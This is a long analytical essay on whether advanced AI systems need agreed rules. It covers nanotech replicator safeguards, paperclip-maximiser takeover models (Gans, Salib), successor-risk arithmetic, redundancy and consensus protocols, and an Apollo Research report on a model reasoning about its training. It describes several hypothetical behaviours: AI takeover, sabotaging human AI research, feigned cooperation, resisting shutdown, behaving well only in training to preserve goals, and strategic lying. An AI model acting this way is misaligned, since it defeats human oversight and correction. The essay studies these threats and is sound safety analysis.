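In the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, each machine receives its instructions from a central transmitter instead of storing them, so it stops copying itself when the transmission stops. A related design makes the machines depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. Kurzweil thinks that broadcasting would make nanotechnology safer than biology, where every cell carries its own instructions, but warns that a determined person could bypass this safeguard.

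The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, combined such designs with rules for people in guidelines that it completed around 2000. According to Freitas and Merkle, who both helped write them, the guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also recommend encrypting blueprints so that any copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense, and programming machines to expire on a set date. Developers should share manufacturing technology only with responsible parties that have accepted the guidelines, and those who refuse should, if possible, be at a competitive disadvantage. This rule about sharing is a norm in the sense used earlier, with exclusion as the penalty for refusing.

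Freitas went further in 2000 and called for an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves on their own. Freitas and Merkle oppose a ban on the whole field because they think it would fail and mainly hold back the responsible groups that might develop defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argues that German missiles hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany, because Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875. One example proves little, but a rule that only careful people obey can do harm.

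"Blue goo" is the name for defensive machines that hunt the grey kind. Freitas calculates that defenders which do not copy themselves can hold goo in check if

defenders' mass ≥ (time to disable one goo machine ÷ goo's copying time) × goo's mass

If a defender can disable a machine in 10 seconds and the machine takes 100 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need a tenth of the goo's mass. Freitas also imagines 10²¹ tiny inspectors visiting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replies that these would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while Freitas assumes that the goo is less efficient than plants. Bradbury (2000) answers that existing sensors could find very small hot spots. This is a good reply about detection, but it doesn't explain how to destroy what the sensors find.

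Early detection may not leave long to act, either. Freitas considers goo that floats in the air and lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide. Instruments measuring sunlight could first detect it when it blocked 1% of the sky, and about three and a half hours later it would block the sky completely. Freitas's proposed defence, a planet-wide net of fine fibres, would take about 24 hours to make a single sweep. Specialised dust monitors might give an earlier warning.

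Kurzweil accepts that Freitas's defenders could work at first, but expects that they will eventually have to copy themselves to keep up. Self-copying defenders spreading quietly through the biosphere would look the same as the first stage of a stealth attack. If two makers released defenders without telling each other, the two groups of machines might attack each other. Freitas recommends research on ways for machines to tell friend from foe, and rival makers would have to agree on a shared system for it to work between their machines.

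| Remedy | Kind of remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions, vitamins, encryption, expiry dates | Built into the machines | A maker leaves them out or someone defeats them |
| Limits on sharing technology, penalties for refusing | Agreed among makers | Some makers stay outside |
| Moratorium on foraging replicators | Agreed among states | Secret work continues |
| Blue goo | Machines imposed on other machines | It is too slow, malfunctions or looks like an attack |

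With the safeguards in the first row, the machines don't need to agree on anything, but their makers might. A single maker that builds every machine can simply include the safeguards, but with many makers the unilateralist's curse applies. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaving the safeguards out, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% with ten makers and over 99% with 100. So if greater capability allows more parties, including AI systems, to build replicators, it increases the need for agreement among those parties.

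## The paperclip maximiser example

A paperclip maximiser, unlike grey goo, could consider an offer, because it has a goal and enough intelligence to see what would help or threaten it. In Bostrom's 2003 essay, an AI with the job of making as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It has no ill will towards people, but they contain atoms it could use and might switch it off. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *paperclip maximizer*, paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a system and because making them, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, arouses little emotion.

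A smaller goal would not necessarily be safer. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI that has to make only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using spare resources to check that there are 32, since every check slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded.

Bostrom also argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep that goal. If the maximiser considered switching to staples, it would still evaluate the switch by how many paperclips would result, and so reject it. Bostrom thinks this motive is more basic than self-preservation for software, because a system that can copy itself loses little when one copy is destroyed, as long as the others still have the goal of making paperclips.

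A paperclip maximiser would enter an agreement only if it expected the agreement to produce more paperclips. It might have reason to make one with its successors or with rivals that have other goals. A singleton without successors would need no agreement, though Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might still avoid technologies that could break it apart.

### Gans's jungle economy

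In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether a paperclip maximiser would create an AI strong enough to take over the world. He models a "jungle" economy, in which strength rather than trade determines who gets what, and a stronger party can take everything a weaker one has. The model assumes that using strength takes no resources and that the weak cannot join forces. Under these assumptions, an AI stronger than every human takes everything, provided that it can always turn extra resources into more paperclips.

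That condition fails today because paperclips need particular materials, but the AI could research ways to use others. In the model, spending θ units on research lets the AI use *r*(θ) units in total, including those spent on research. It stops when one more unit of research would make only one more unit usable. For example, if *r*(θ) = 20√θ, it spends 100 units on research and can use 200 in total, which leaves 100 for paperclips.

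The AI also starts out weak and has to pay for strength. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) and lets it take whatever weaker people hold, so it chooses *y* to maximise what is left:

∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

The AI takes over completely if every increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, which means *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for all *s*. Suppose that *f*(*s*) is 10 for everyone and that reaching strength *y* uses up 4*y*² units. Adding strength then uses up 8*y* per unit, which never exceeds 8, so the AI goes all the way to *y* = 1, where it takes 10 units and has 6 left. If reaching strength *y* uses up 10*y*² units instead, the AI stops at *y* = 0.5, where it takes 5 units, uses up 2.5 and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone. The AI must also supply each step from what it has already taken, so it needs a first step that uses up nothing, such as persuading somebody to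 help.

Gans then also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength takes an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI now has the same problem that humans had with it. As Gans writes in a VoxEU column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, "Our control problem is the AI's control problem too." The paperclip AI has no strength of its own, so the specialist would take its resources and spend them all on becoming stronger. That would leave nothing for making paperclips, so the paperclip AI leaves the specialist off. It would still create AIs that do research, because they have no strength with which to seize anything. Those AIs would refuse to create a strength specialist for the same reason the paperclip AI does. The paperclip AI could then get resources only through voluntary trade, which leaves no human worse off.

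The paper considers two ways the paperclip AI might avoid this problem. It might design the specialist to hand over its gains and then stop. Gans doubts that this would work, because the specialist could never be certain that its job was finished and would keep itself running and gaining strength in case it was needed again. Alternatively, an AI might become stronger as a single system while keeping its original goal. Gans leaves open whether this could happen, but accepts that it would make the takeover possible again.

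Critics on LessWrong thought the AI gave up too easily. Its goal already exists as code, so copying it might be much easier than turning human values into code. (Others replied that the goal may not be in a separate piece of code that can be copied.) The critics also argued that the AI does not need to be sure of success, because its alternative to taking a chance on an astronomical number of paperclips is making a few in a factory. And it cannot wait for somebody else to find a safe method, as a human researcher might, because nobody else is trying to fill the universe with paperclips.

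### Salib on self-improvement

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's two assumptions. Suppose a paperclip AI builds a more capable successor and tells it to collect steel. The successor may start by taking apart the hardware the original AI runs on.

Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the parent cares only about the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal will compete with it for the same metal. The parent could instead train the successor on a shared measure of success, but AI systems often learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success during training. Salib's example is an AI that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to pick up every key it found. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected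 all of them, although half were useless.

An AI trained to make paperclips might come to care about bending metal, while its successor discovers casting and comes to care about that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard the change as a disaster. The first AI couldn't simply copy its love of bending into the successor, because that preference would be spread over billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

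Whether an AI acts on this danger depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib expects them to come in that order. Recognising the risk seems to require only some of the knowledge needed for self-improvement, and there are many more ways to make a system more capable than to do so while preserving its goals. If this is right, AIs of roughly human ability will understand the danger and, given the choice, stop improving themselves until they can preserve their goals. Salib admits that other orders look worse for humans, such as one in which AIs learn to preserve their goals before they can improve themselves. But humans can already improve AI, so if preserving goals were the easier problem, humans would probably solve it soon too.

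When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at AI research. The order has held so far, since AI systems now do much of that research and nobody has a reliable way to fix their goals, but there is no sign of the pause. Hemmadi (2026), in *Anthropic says world needs option to slow AI development*, reports that in June AI could not yet build better AI on its own but already wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code. The absence of a pause is weak evidence against Salib, because these systems work under human direction and may have no lasting goals to protect.

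One reply to Salib is that many improvements barely affect a system's goals. An AI could run on faster chips, gather better information, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each job. Salib grants that better hardware is relatively safe, but says that building it might require a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. Exact copies could also become competitors if each cared only about its own output.

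Another suggestion is to improve in small steps and restore a backup if the goal changes. Salib, writing on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, answers that the changed system would not want to go back, since it would want to protect its new goal. So something that had not changed, such as the parent, would have to hold the power to restore the backup and remain strong enough to use it.

Another reply is that if a simple goal is easier to pass on than a complicated one, fear of successors would hold back an AI with humane values more than a paperclip maximiser. This is uncertain, because a goal that is simple to state may still be hard to find and copy inside a trained network.

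Finally, Salib argues that even if every AI would rather not improve itself, each may do so for fear that the others will. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this more easily than humans because there may be only a few of them at first, and because they might show one another their code or recognise one another as copies. They might also sabotage human attempts to build something better by adding bugs to code or corrupting data. In a footnote, Salib suggests that "everyone improves" and "nobody improves" may both be equilibria, in which case the AIs would mainly need to trust one another not to improve. Either way, an AI that fears its own successors has more need of an agreement with its rivals, because it cannot safely stop improving unless they stop too.

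### How much risk a successor is worth

A simple calculation tests both arguments. Suppose that a successor would multiply the number of paperclips by *k*, but has a chance *r* of dropping the goal and making none. A system that cares only about the expected number of paperclips should build it if

*k*(1 − *r*) > 1

With *k* = 10, it should accept any risk below 90%.

In Gans's model the power-seeking AI is certain to betray its creator, so *r* = 1 and no value of *k* is large enough. At *r* = 0.99, however, the system should go ahead if the successor would multiply output by more than 100. In a 2017 blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans writes that the AI has to be "100 percent certain" that it can keep control, but by this calculation it should accept some risk of losing control if *k* is large enough.

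Salib's pause depends on how much the system stands to gain, which depends on how much it already has. If output is proportional to resources, a system that holds a share *h* of all resources can multiply its output by at most 1/*h*. The condition then becomes *r* < 1 − *h*.

| Share of all resources already held | Largest possible *k* | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
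| 10% | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 5% |

A system is therefore more cautious the more power it already holds. This counts against Salib's expectation that the pause will come when AIs reach roughly human ability, because a new AI at that level might own almost nothing and so have nearly everything to gain. The pause would be more likely later, once one system dominated. By the same reasoning, humans, who control most of the Earth's resources, should be much more careful about creating powerful successors than a newly built AI would be.

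The table may make the dominant system look more cautious than it is, because a successor might also use resources better. If the successor could make twice as many paperclips from the same metal, a system with 95% of everything should accept a risk of up to 52.5%. Danger from outside, such as a strong rival, can also lead a powerful system to accept a high risk. Suppose the dominant system has a 50% chance of being destroyed if it does not improve, and would be safe if it did. Its expected output without a successor is halved, so the highest acceptable risk is again 52.5%.

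A weak system would accept less risk if each extra paperclip mattered less to it. For example, if it valued the square root of the number of paperclips, the highest risk it would accept with *k* = 10 would fall from 90% to 68%.

Sensible gambles can also add up to a bad result. Suppose a small system and each of its successors can build a new version that will make ten times as many paperclips if it keeps the goal, but has a 50% chance of losing it. Every step is worth taking because it multiplies expected output by five. But after ten steps, the chance that the latest version still has the goal is only about 0.1%, and all of the huge expected output depends on that chance.

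An agreement with the successor would help little. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem that Goldstein describes, because the successor cannot promise anything until it exists, and by then it may be the stronger party. The parent has to give the successor the right goal beforehand or keep some control over it afterwards.

Other systems have more reason to want an agreement, because they share the risk but not the gain. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. A small system holds 1 unit, its neighbours hold 90, and 9 are unclaimed. The small system can build a successor that would use the unclaimed units to multiply its output by ten, but has a 50% chance of dropping the goal (*r* = 0.5). Building it raises the small system's expected output by 4, from 1 to 5. If the successor drops the goal, however, it takes a fifth of what the neighbours hold, so their expected loss is 0.5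 × 0.2 × 90 = 9 units. A rule that allowed only successors with *r* below 5% would cut that expected loss to less than 0.9 units, but the small system might have to wait a long time before it could build one.

The calculation suggests that the AIs in *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* would disagree about how strictly to limit their successors. Those with a lot to lose would want tight limits, and those with little to lose would want to be left alone.

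### Bargaining with a staple maximiser

Suppose the paperclip maximiser meets an equally powerful AI whose only goal is to make staples. A piece of wire can't be both a paperclip and a staple, so the two systems compete for wire. They still share some interests, because a war that destroyed wire would hurt both, and both could use the same mines, power stations and defences.

The two maximisers would first have to divide the wire and decide what happens if one later becomes stronger. They would also need rules about weapons, dangerous experiments and the successors each may build, since an accident or a rogue successor could stop both from producing anything.

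A forum post, *Defect or Cooperate*, uses a paperclip maximiser called Clippy to argue that such a bargain can be worthwhile. In its example, ten AIs of about equal power are cooperating, and any of them can turn on the rest. If the other nine have a 99% chance of destroying a traitor in time, attacking gives Clippy a 1% chance of getting everything, which is worth much less than a safe tenth. Attacking is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 10%. The post adds that many goals overlap, so cooperation could give Clippy "far more than just 1⁄10 of everything". With paperclips and staples, the overlap would be mostly in shared facilities.

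The bargain depends on each side believing the other's promises. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI may therefore want to change its own goals. Bostrom allows for this as an exception to his point about keeping a goal. A paperclip maximiser could adopt a new goal if it expected the change to bring more paperclips, which might happen if other systems could see the new goal and treated the maximiser better because of it.

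Suppose Alice can help the AI make 10 extra paperclips, and the AI promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 3. Once Alice has helped, the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. If the AI visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips, keeping the promise becomes the better choice. Alice then helps, and the AI ends up with 7 more paperclips instead of none. The new goal deters the AI from breaking its promise, as the penalty that maintains a norm would, without anyone having to punish it.

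The AI would not want to make itself incapable of lying, though. Miller and colleagues imagine that it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it is. An AI that cannot lie will say its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when its castle is destroyed and 10 when its fields are raided, it loses 50 on average if it cannot lie, but only 10 if it is known to be capable of lying.

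Changing a goal can also go wrong. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser win each other's trust by both adopting a goal that gives the two products equal weight. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both accept. The former paperclip maximiser agreed to each change, and it now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

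The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. But this would make it a less reliable partner, because others would know that the old goal still limits what it will do. They may also suspect it of hiding a program that will eventually restore the old goal. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to search themselves for such programs, since a system that has really changed would not want to change back.

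How much an AI changes its goals depends on its surroundings. One that is far stronger than everyone else doesn't need to please anybody and can keep its original goal. An AI with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. In the extreme case, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind dies. If caring more about being a good ally, or a dangerous enemy, brings in more resources, each AI has to care about this slightly more than its competitors do. Eventually almost nothing is left of the original goals, and the survivors may all want nearly the same thing. Each would still want its own survival, so they could go on fighting.

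The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to limit how much of their original goals they give up. All of them would keep more of what they care about, but each would gain by secretly exceeding the limit. For example, a paperclip maximiser might promise to keep at least half its concern for paperclips, then win a neighbour's favour by going below half in a way only that neighbour could see. Under this much competition, a system cannot keep its goal just by guarding it well, because systems that guard their goals die out.

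## The objection that a capable system could keep itself stable

An AI facing less competition could put much of its ability into keeping itself stable. A more capable system is better at finding and repairing its own faults, keeping backup copies and predicting the results of its experiments. If these skills grow faster than the damage it can cause, the system is in less danger as it becomes more powerful, and it gains less from an agreement with others.

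The earlier definition of need shows how this could happen. Suppose a weak system expects to lose 10 without a protocol and 4 with one, and the protocol costs 1. Its need is 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. A capable system has ten times as much at risk, but its own safeguards prevent 99% of the losses, so it expects to lose 1 without the protocol and 0.4 with it. If the protocol still costs 1, the capable system's need is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, which means it is better off without the protocol.

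### A fragile machine or a robust one

In the LessWrong post *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) argues that an AI's own breakdown would be a serious danger to it. The post criticises the model in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, in which extra resources never harm an AI, and a powerful AI has reason to reshape the regions where humans live unless its goal gives those regions some value of their own. Neyer objects that the AI in the model knows everything, does not depend on its own parts and never wears out. Each simplification may be harmless alone, but together they hide most of the ways the AI could destroy itself.

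A real AI would depend on processors, cooling pumps and power stations, and a collapse in world trade could leave it without spare parts. It might also take apart something it needed, believing it was free to use the material. As it grew, it would find it harder to work out everything it depended on. If it copied itself to a second data centre, it might create a competitor. Neyer imagines two copies that each conclude the other is damaged, with no way to settle the matter. Neyer therefore thinks the AI's safest course may be to support all the complex agents around it, including humans.

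Donald Hobson, in the comments on Neyer's post, thinks this describes only a new AI. Hobson expects that it would soon stop relying on human-made chips and build itself from self-repairing machines with several spares for everything, until it estimated its chance of breaking down at around 10⁻⁴⁰. Copies could settle disagreements by a majority vote among three of them or by a cryptographic consensus protocol. Hobson also finds it odd that an AI would help humans, whose goals differ from its own, while fearing an exact copy of itself. Both attitudes can make sense, though, because a copy may be less likely than a human to turn against the AI but able to do far more damage if it does.

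Richard Ngo, another commenter, would trust copies of himself much more than the rest of the world. He suggests asking what an AI would have to invent before breakdown stopped being a serious risk. Neyer, who worked on data-centre reliability at Google, grants that many of the problems are solvable but says it is very hard even to get a robot to reseat optical cables reliably. Neyer proposes watching for a sealed data centre that can repair everything inside it.

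If Hobson is right, an AI depends on others most when it is new and weak. Its need for good relations with them would fall as it became more capable, which is the reverse of the claim. Nobody can test this directly, because AI systems still rely on people for chips, electricity and repairs. But engineers already use simple versions of the mechanisms Hobson mentions and understand their limits well.

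### Spare copies

In triple redundancy, three copies do the same calculation and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. If each copy fails independently with probability *p*, the vote fails when two or three copies do, which has probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, over 30 times lower than for a single copy. More copies reduce it further, and 55 are enough to bring it below 10⁻⁴⁰, so Hobson's figure is not absurd.

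But the figure depends on the copies failing separately. If a tenth of all faults affect every copy at once, the chance of a shared fault is 0.001, however many copies there are. With three copies, the remaining faults add about 0.0002, bringing the total to 0.0012.

| Number of copies | Chance of failure if all faults are separate | Chance of failure if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
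| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| 55 | under 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0010 |

Even if only one fault in a billion is shared, the risk cannot fall below 10⁻¹¹. To reach 10⁻⁴⁰, an AI would have to be almost certain that no bug or false belief affects all its copies. If 55 copies had calculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb from the same physics, they would all have made the same mistake about lithium. Copies with different designs would share fewer faults but be more likely to disagree about what to do.

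A vote can even increase the error rate. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time. This could happen with an experiment in unfamiliar physics, where every copy might be wrong more often than right. The voter can fail too, which is why the computer that guided the Saturn rockets had three voters at each stage.

### Backups that cannot mutate

The objection is strongest for copying errors. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, about whether a paperclip maximiser spread across space would drift over very long periods, argued that cryptographic hashes and backups make the analogy with biological mutation fail completely. A hash works like the checksums in the grey goo example, and the system can replace any copy whose hash does not match the original's.

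The system would almost always notice random errors, so it would lose the original only if every backup failed between two checks. With ten separate backups, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in that time, the chance of losing them all is 10⁻³⁰. The error threshold that limits self-copying machines would therefore not stop the system from preserving a stored goal.

Another commenter replied that the maximiser might neglect cryptography because making paperclips seemed more urgent. It would probably have error correction anyway, since advanced computers need it to work. Hard drives, for example, reserve part of every sector for it.

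The original comment made an important exception, that a goal could still drift through bad decisions. A hash can confirm that the wording of a goal is unchanged, but the system must also interpret that wording. If it decides after centuries of learning that a simulated paperclip counts as a paperclip, the hash will still match but the system's behaviour will change. A system also has to alter parts of itself to learn, and a hash cannot show whether what it learned is useful or harmful.

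### Copies that disagree

Sailors once faced a problem like that of Neyer's two data centres. They used clocks called chronometers to work out their longitude, and if a ship's two chronometers disagreed, nobody could tell which was wrong. The old saying was therefore to take one or three, but never two. Three are enough if each clock shows the same time to everyone who looks at it, but a faulty AI copy might send different messages to different copies, and then three copies are too few.

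*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares the parts of a computer system to generals camped around an enemy city. They have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. The loyal generals must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order.

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, A and B. The commander tells A to attack, but B tells A that the commander said "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and A cannot tell which. If lieutenants always obey the order they heard directly from the commander, a treacherous commander can make A attack while B retreats. If A does anything else, a lying B can make A disobey a loyal commander.

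A third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one of them lies about a loyal commander's order, the other two still have two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports and so make the same decision. In general, tolerating *f* faulty copies takes *n* copies in total, where

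*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A system with 100 copies can therefore cope with 33 faulty ones.

Unforgeable written messages remove this limit, as Lamport and colleagues show. If a commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can compare them and discover the deception. Signing a message takes little computation, so the kind of cryptographic protocol Hobson suggests is realistic. But a signature proves only who sent a message. A copy whose goal has changed may still have its signing key, and if most copies have changed in the same way, a majority vote will favour the new goal.

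Repairs also have to keep up with the faults. Suppose there are 100 copies, and 1% of the sound ones become faulty each month. Without repairs, more than 33 will be faulty after a little over three years. If the system restores every faulty copy monthly, usually no more than one or two will be faulty at a time.

### Proving that a rewrite is safe

Backups preserve the old version, but a system that modifies itself to improve also needs some assurance about the new one. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and the available information about its surroundings. One part of the program does ordinary work while another searches for proofs. The machine makes a change once it finds a proof that doing so now would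 serve the goal better than continuing to look for alternatives. It can change any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The machine compares making a change now with waiting for a better one, so it will not make a small improvement that it predicts would rule out a larger one. But the proof depends on the axioms, and a false assumption about physics could lead the machine to make a disastrous change that it had proved to be an improvement. Many useful changes may also have no proof, or none that the machine could find in a reasonable time.

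In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further problem in their work on tiling agents, which build successors like themselves. Suppose a parent agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a cleverer child that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent cannot check all the child's future actions, because the child will think of things that the parent cannot. Instead, it has to reason that the child will act only when it has proved an action safe, that whatever the axioms prove is true, and that the child's actions will therefore be safe.

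A theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks this reasoning. If a set of axioms can prove the statement "if these axioms prove X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Axioms that could prove this statement for every X could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So a parent with consistent axioms cannot show that proofs from those axioms are always trustworthy, and cannot approve a child that relies on them.

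The parent could approve a child with weaker axioms, because the parent's axioms can include the assumption that the child's are sound. But that child would have to make its own child weaker still. If the first parent starts with ten such levels of trust, the family has to stop building successors after about ten generations. Researchers have proposed several ways round this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, such as letting an agent assign probabilities to statements instead of requiring proof.

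Bukatin thinks the research on self-modifying systems gave the Löbian obstacle too much attention. Proofs can also fail because the formal description does not match the world, because the proof-checking software is faulty, or because people make mistakes in using it, which Bukatin says happened before the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. A system will therefore need testing, checks while it runs and redundancy, whether or not the obstacle is overcome. This seems right as a defence of the objection, which requires only that the risk be low, but the risk has to stay low over many rewrites.

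### Many rewrites

If every rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the goal, the goal has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 rewrites. Bukatin concludes that the chance of failure must fall quickly enough as the system improves. If it starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite, the total risk never exceeds 2%. If it falls more slowly, from 1% for the first rewrite to a half of 1% for the second, a third of 1% for the third and so on, the goal has an 87% chance of surviving a million rewrites but no chance of surviving forever. Each version must also care whether its successor will be as careful in making the next one.

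Bukatin conjectures that gradual change makes it easier to keep important properties. Small steps help a lot, however, only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step. Suppose one large change has a 20% chance of losing the goal, and the system divides it into ten equal parts. If risk is proportional to size, each part has a 2% chance of failure and the total is about 18%, which is hardly better. If risk is proportional to the square of the size, each part has a 0.2% chance and the total is only about 2%. It is plausible that risk falls this fast, since the effects of a small change are often easier to work out, as Bukatin says, but nobody has shown it for very capable systems.

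Bukatin also suggests that a system could run new components slowly at first, install them in only a few copies, or reduce the strength of their outputs until it had more confidence in them. It could also keep some older copies running unchanged indefinitely. This would address the weakness of redundancy, because a bad update would no longer affect every copy at once.

All of this takes time, and a system that tests each improvement for a year may fall behind rivals that install theirs immediately. It may therefore be able to stay cautious only if its rivals are cautious too. In that case, keeping itself stable would depend on the kind of agreement that the objection says is unnecessary.

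### How one current model reasons about its training

Today's AI models do not control their own training, but their behaviour during training influences what later versions will be like. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model's reasoning occasionally included the possibility that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. They had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and noticed it in transcripts of ordinary tests that did not mention training.

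The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting appear to be ones it thought its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use similar reasoning to preserve goals its developers would want to remove, by behaving well only during training. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn rewards in training.

The report is evidence that a model can, unprompted, think about how its present actions will change its successors. This is part of the foresight that the objection relies on. The report does not show that this reasoning kept any goal stable. Stable goals would also have both benefits and risks for everyone else, since a bad goal that lasts is worse than one that training can correct.

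### Effects outside the machine

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, argues that error correction could never be enough because the changes that matter most happen outside the machine. The argument is called substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material an AI runs on. An AI's parts wear out, so an AI that no longer relied on people would have to run its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Its parts would affect their surroundings in countless small ways, some of which would happen to help parts of that kind last longer or multiply. Those parts would become more common even if nobody intended it, and the surroundings would gradually change to suit them. Hardware can work in conditions that would kill people, so Ellen expects the process to end in human extinction. Landry estimates that extinction across whole ecosystems would take less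 than 500 years.

The AI could try to prevent this by measuring the effects of its parts, predicting the results and correcting anything that conflicted with its goal. Ellen thinks this would fail because monitoring everything that a piece of code does to the world takes more code than the piece contains, so the task outgrows the system. Corrections also take time, and a tiny effect can become a large one before it is corrected. Selection also acts on every effect, including those that nobody measures.

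One critic answers that a superintelligent AI with good goals would notice the danger and avoid it. The critic imagines the AI designing a successor so well protected that almost none of its copies would become corrupted before the end of the universe. Ellen replies that the critic expects too much of error-correcting codes, which protect data but do not control what the machinery does to the world. Another critic accepts that the pressure exists but doubts that it is irresistible, citing India, where most Hindus have refused for centuries to eat cows. Ellen responds that centuries are a short time in evolution, and that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal.

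Ellen is right that no system can monitor all its effects, but a system may not need to. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air. However, a system does need to identify which effects matter, and it may do so too late. Manufacturers adopted CFCs as refrigerants partly because they were unreactive, and chemists realised only decades later that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

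Selection also requires differences that pass from one generation of parts to the next. If a factory builds every part from the same hash-checked design, a part that lasts longer does not affect the design of later parts. Learned code can pass on such differences, because the system spreads whatever seems to work, along with any side effects. The danger Ellen describes is therefore more serious for systems whose parts learn freely and share what they learn, but the argument does not show that extinction is unavoidable.

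Even if Ellen is right, an agreement among AIs might not help much. Systems that could not track their own effects could hardly report them to each other, so the expected loss would be high with or without a protocol.

### Rules among copies

Majority votes and consensus methods are rules of behaviour. For example, the rule that a copy must stop if it loses the vote is a behavioural protocol in the sense used earlier. A system running 100 copies needs more such rules than a system running one. If more capable systems run more copies, the need for shared rules grows with capability, even within a single system.

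The copies' need for rules supports the original claim less than it seems to, because the claim is about rules that the parties agree on. One designer can write the rules into every copy, as with exact copies of grey goo, so the copies have nothing to bargain over. A copy with the same goal as the rest gives up almost nothing by shutting down after it loses a vote. Adding copies increases the need for rules but creates almost no need for agreement.

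That holds only while the copies have the same goal. Aaro Salosensaari, also commenting on Neyer's post, points out that copies in different places will receive different information and end up in different states. One of them might change its goal and pretend to cooperate to seize the original's resources. Salosensaari suggests that an AI might prefer a limited helper that can prove its goal is still compatible and will shut down when its job is done, but adds that this sounds much like the alignment problem humans find so difficult.

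A copy with a new goal has a reason to resist shutting down after it loses a vote, because shutting down means giving up that goal. The shutdown rule then needs enforcement, as it would between strangers. While such copies are few, the rest can overrule them and restore them from backups. Once they are numerous or strong enough to prevent this, the original system has become several parties that may have to bargain. Copies that each care only about their own output would be in this position from the start.

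None of these mechanisms restrains anyone outside the system. If another AI runs an experiment with a 0.1% chance of destroying the planet, 55 copies on that planet face the same 0.1% risk as one copy. The system could spread its copies over several planets, but that would not protect it from the kind of space-time accident mishka fears if the effects reached all of them.

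## Whether capable systems could keep the peace without agreed rules, and whom their rules would cover

AI systems that can hurt one another need some way of dealing with one another, though perhaps not standing rules. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names four alternatives. One AI might dominate the rest. Rivals might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. They might merge into one mind, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust to represent them.

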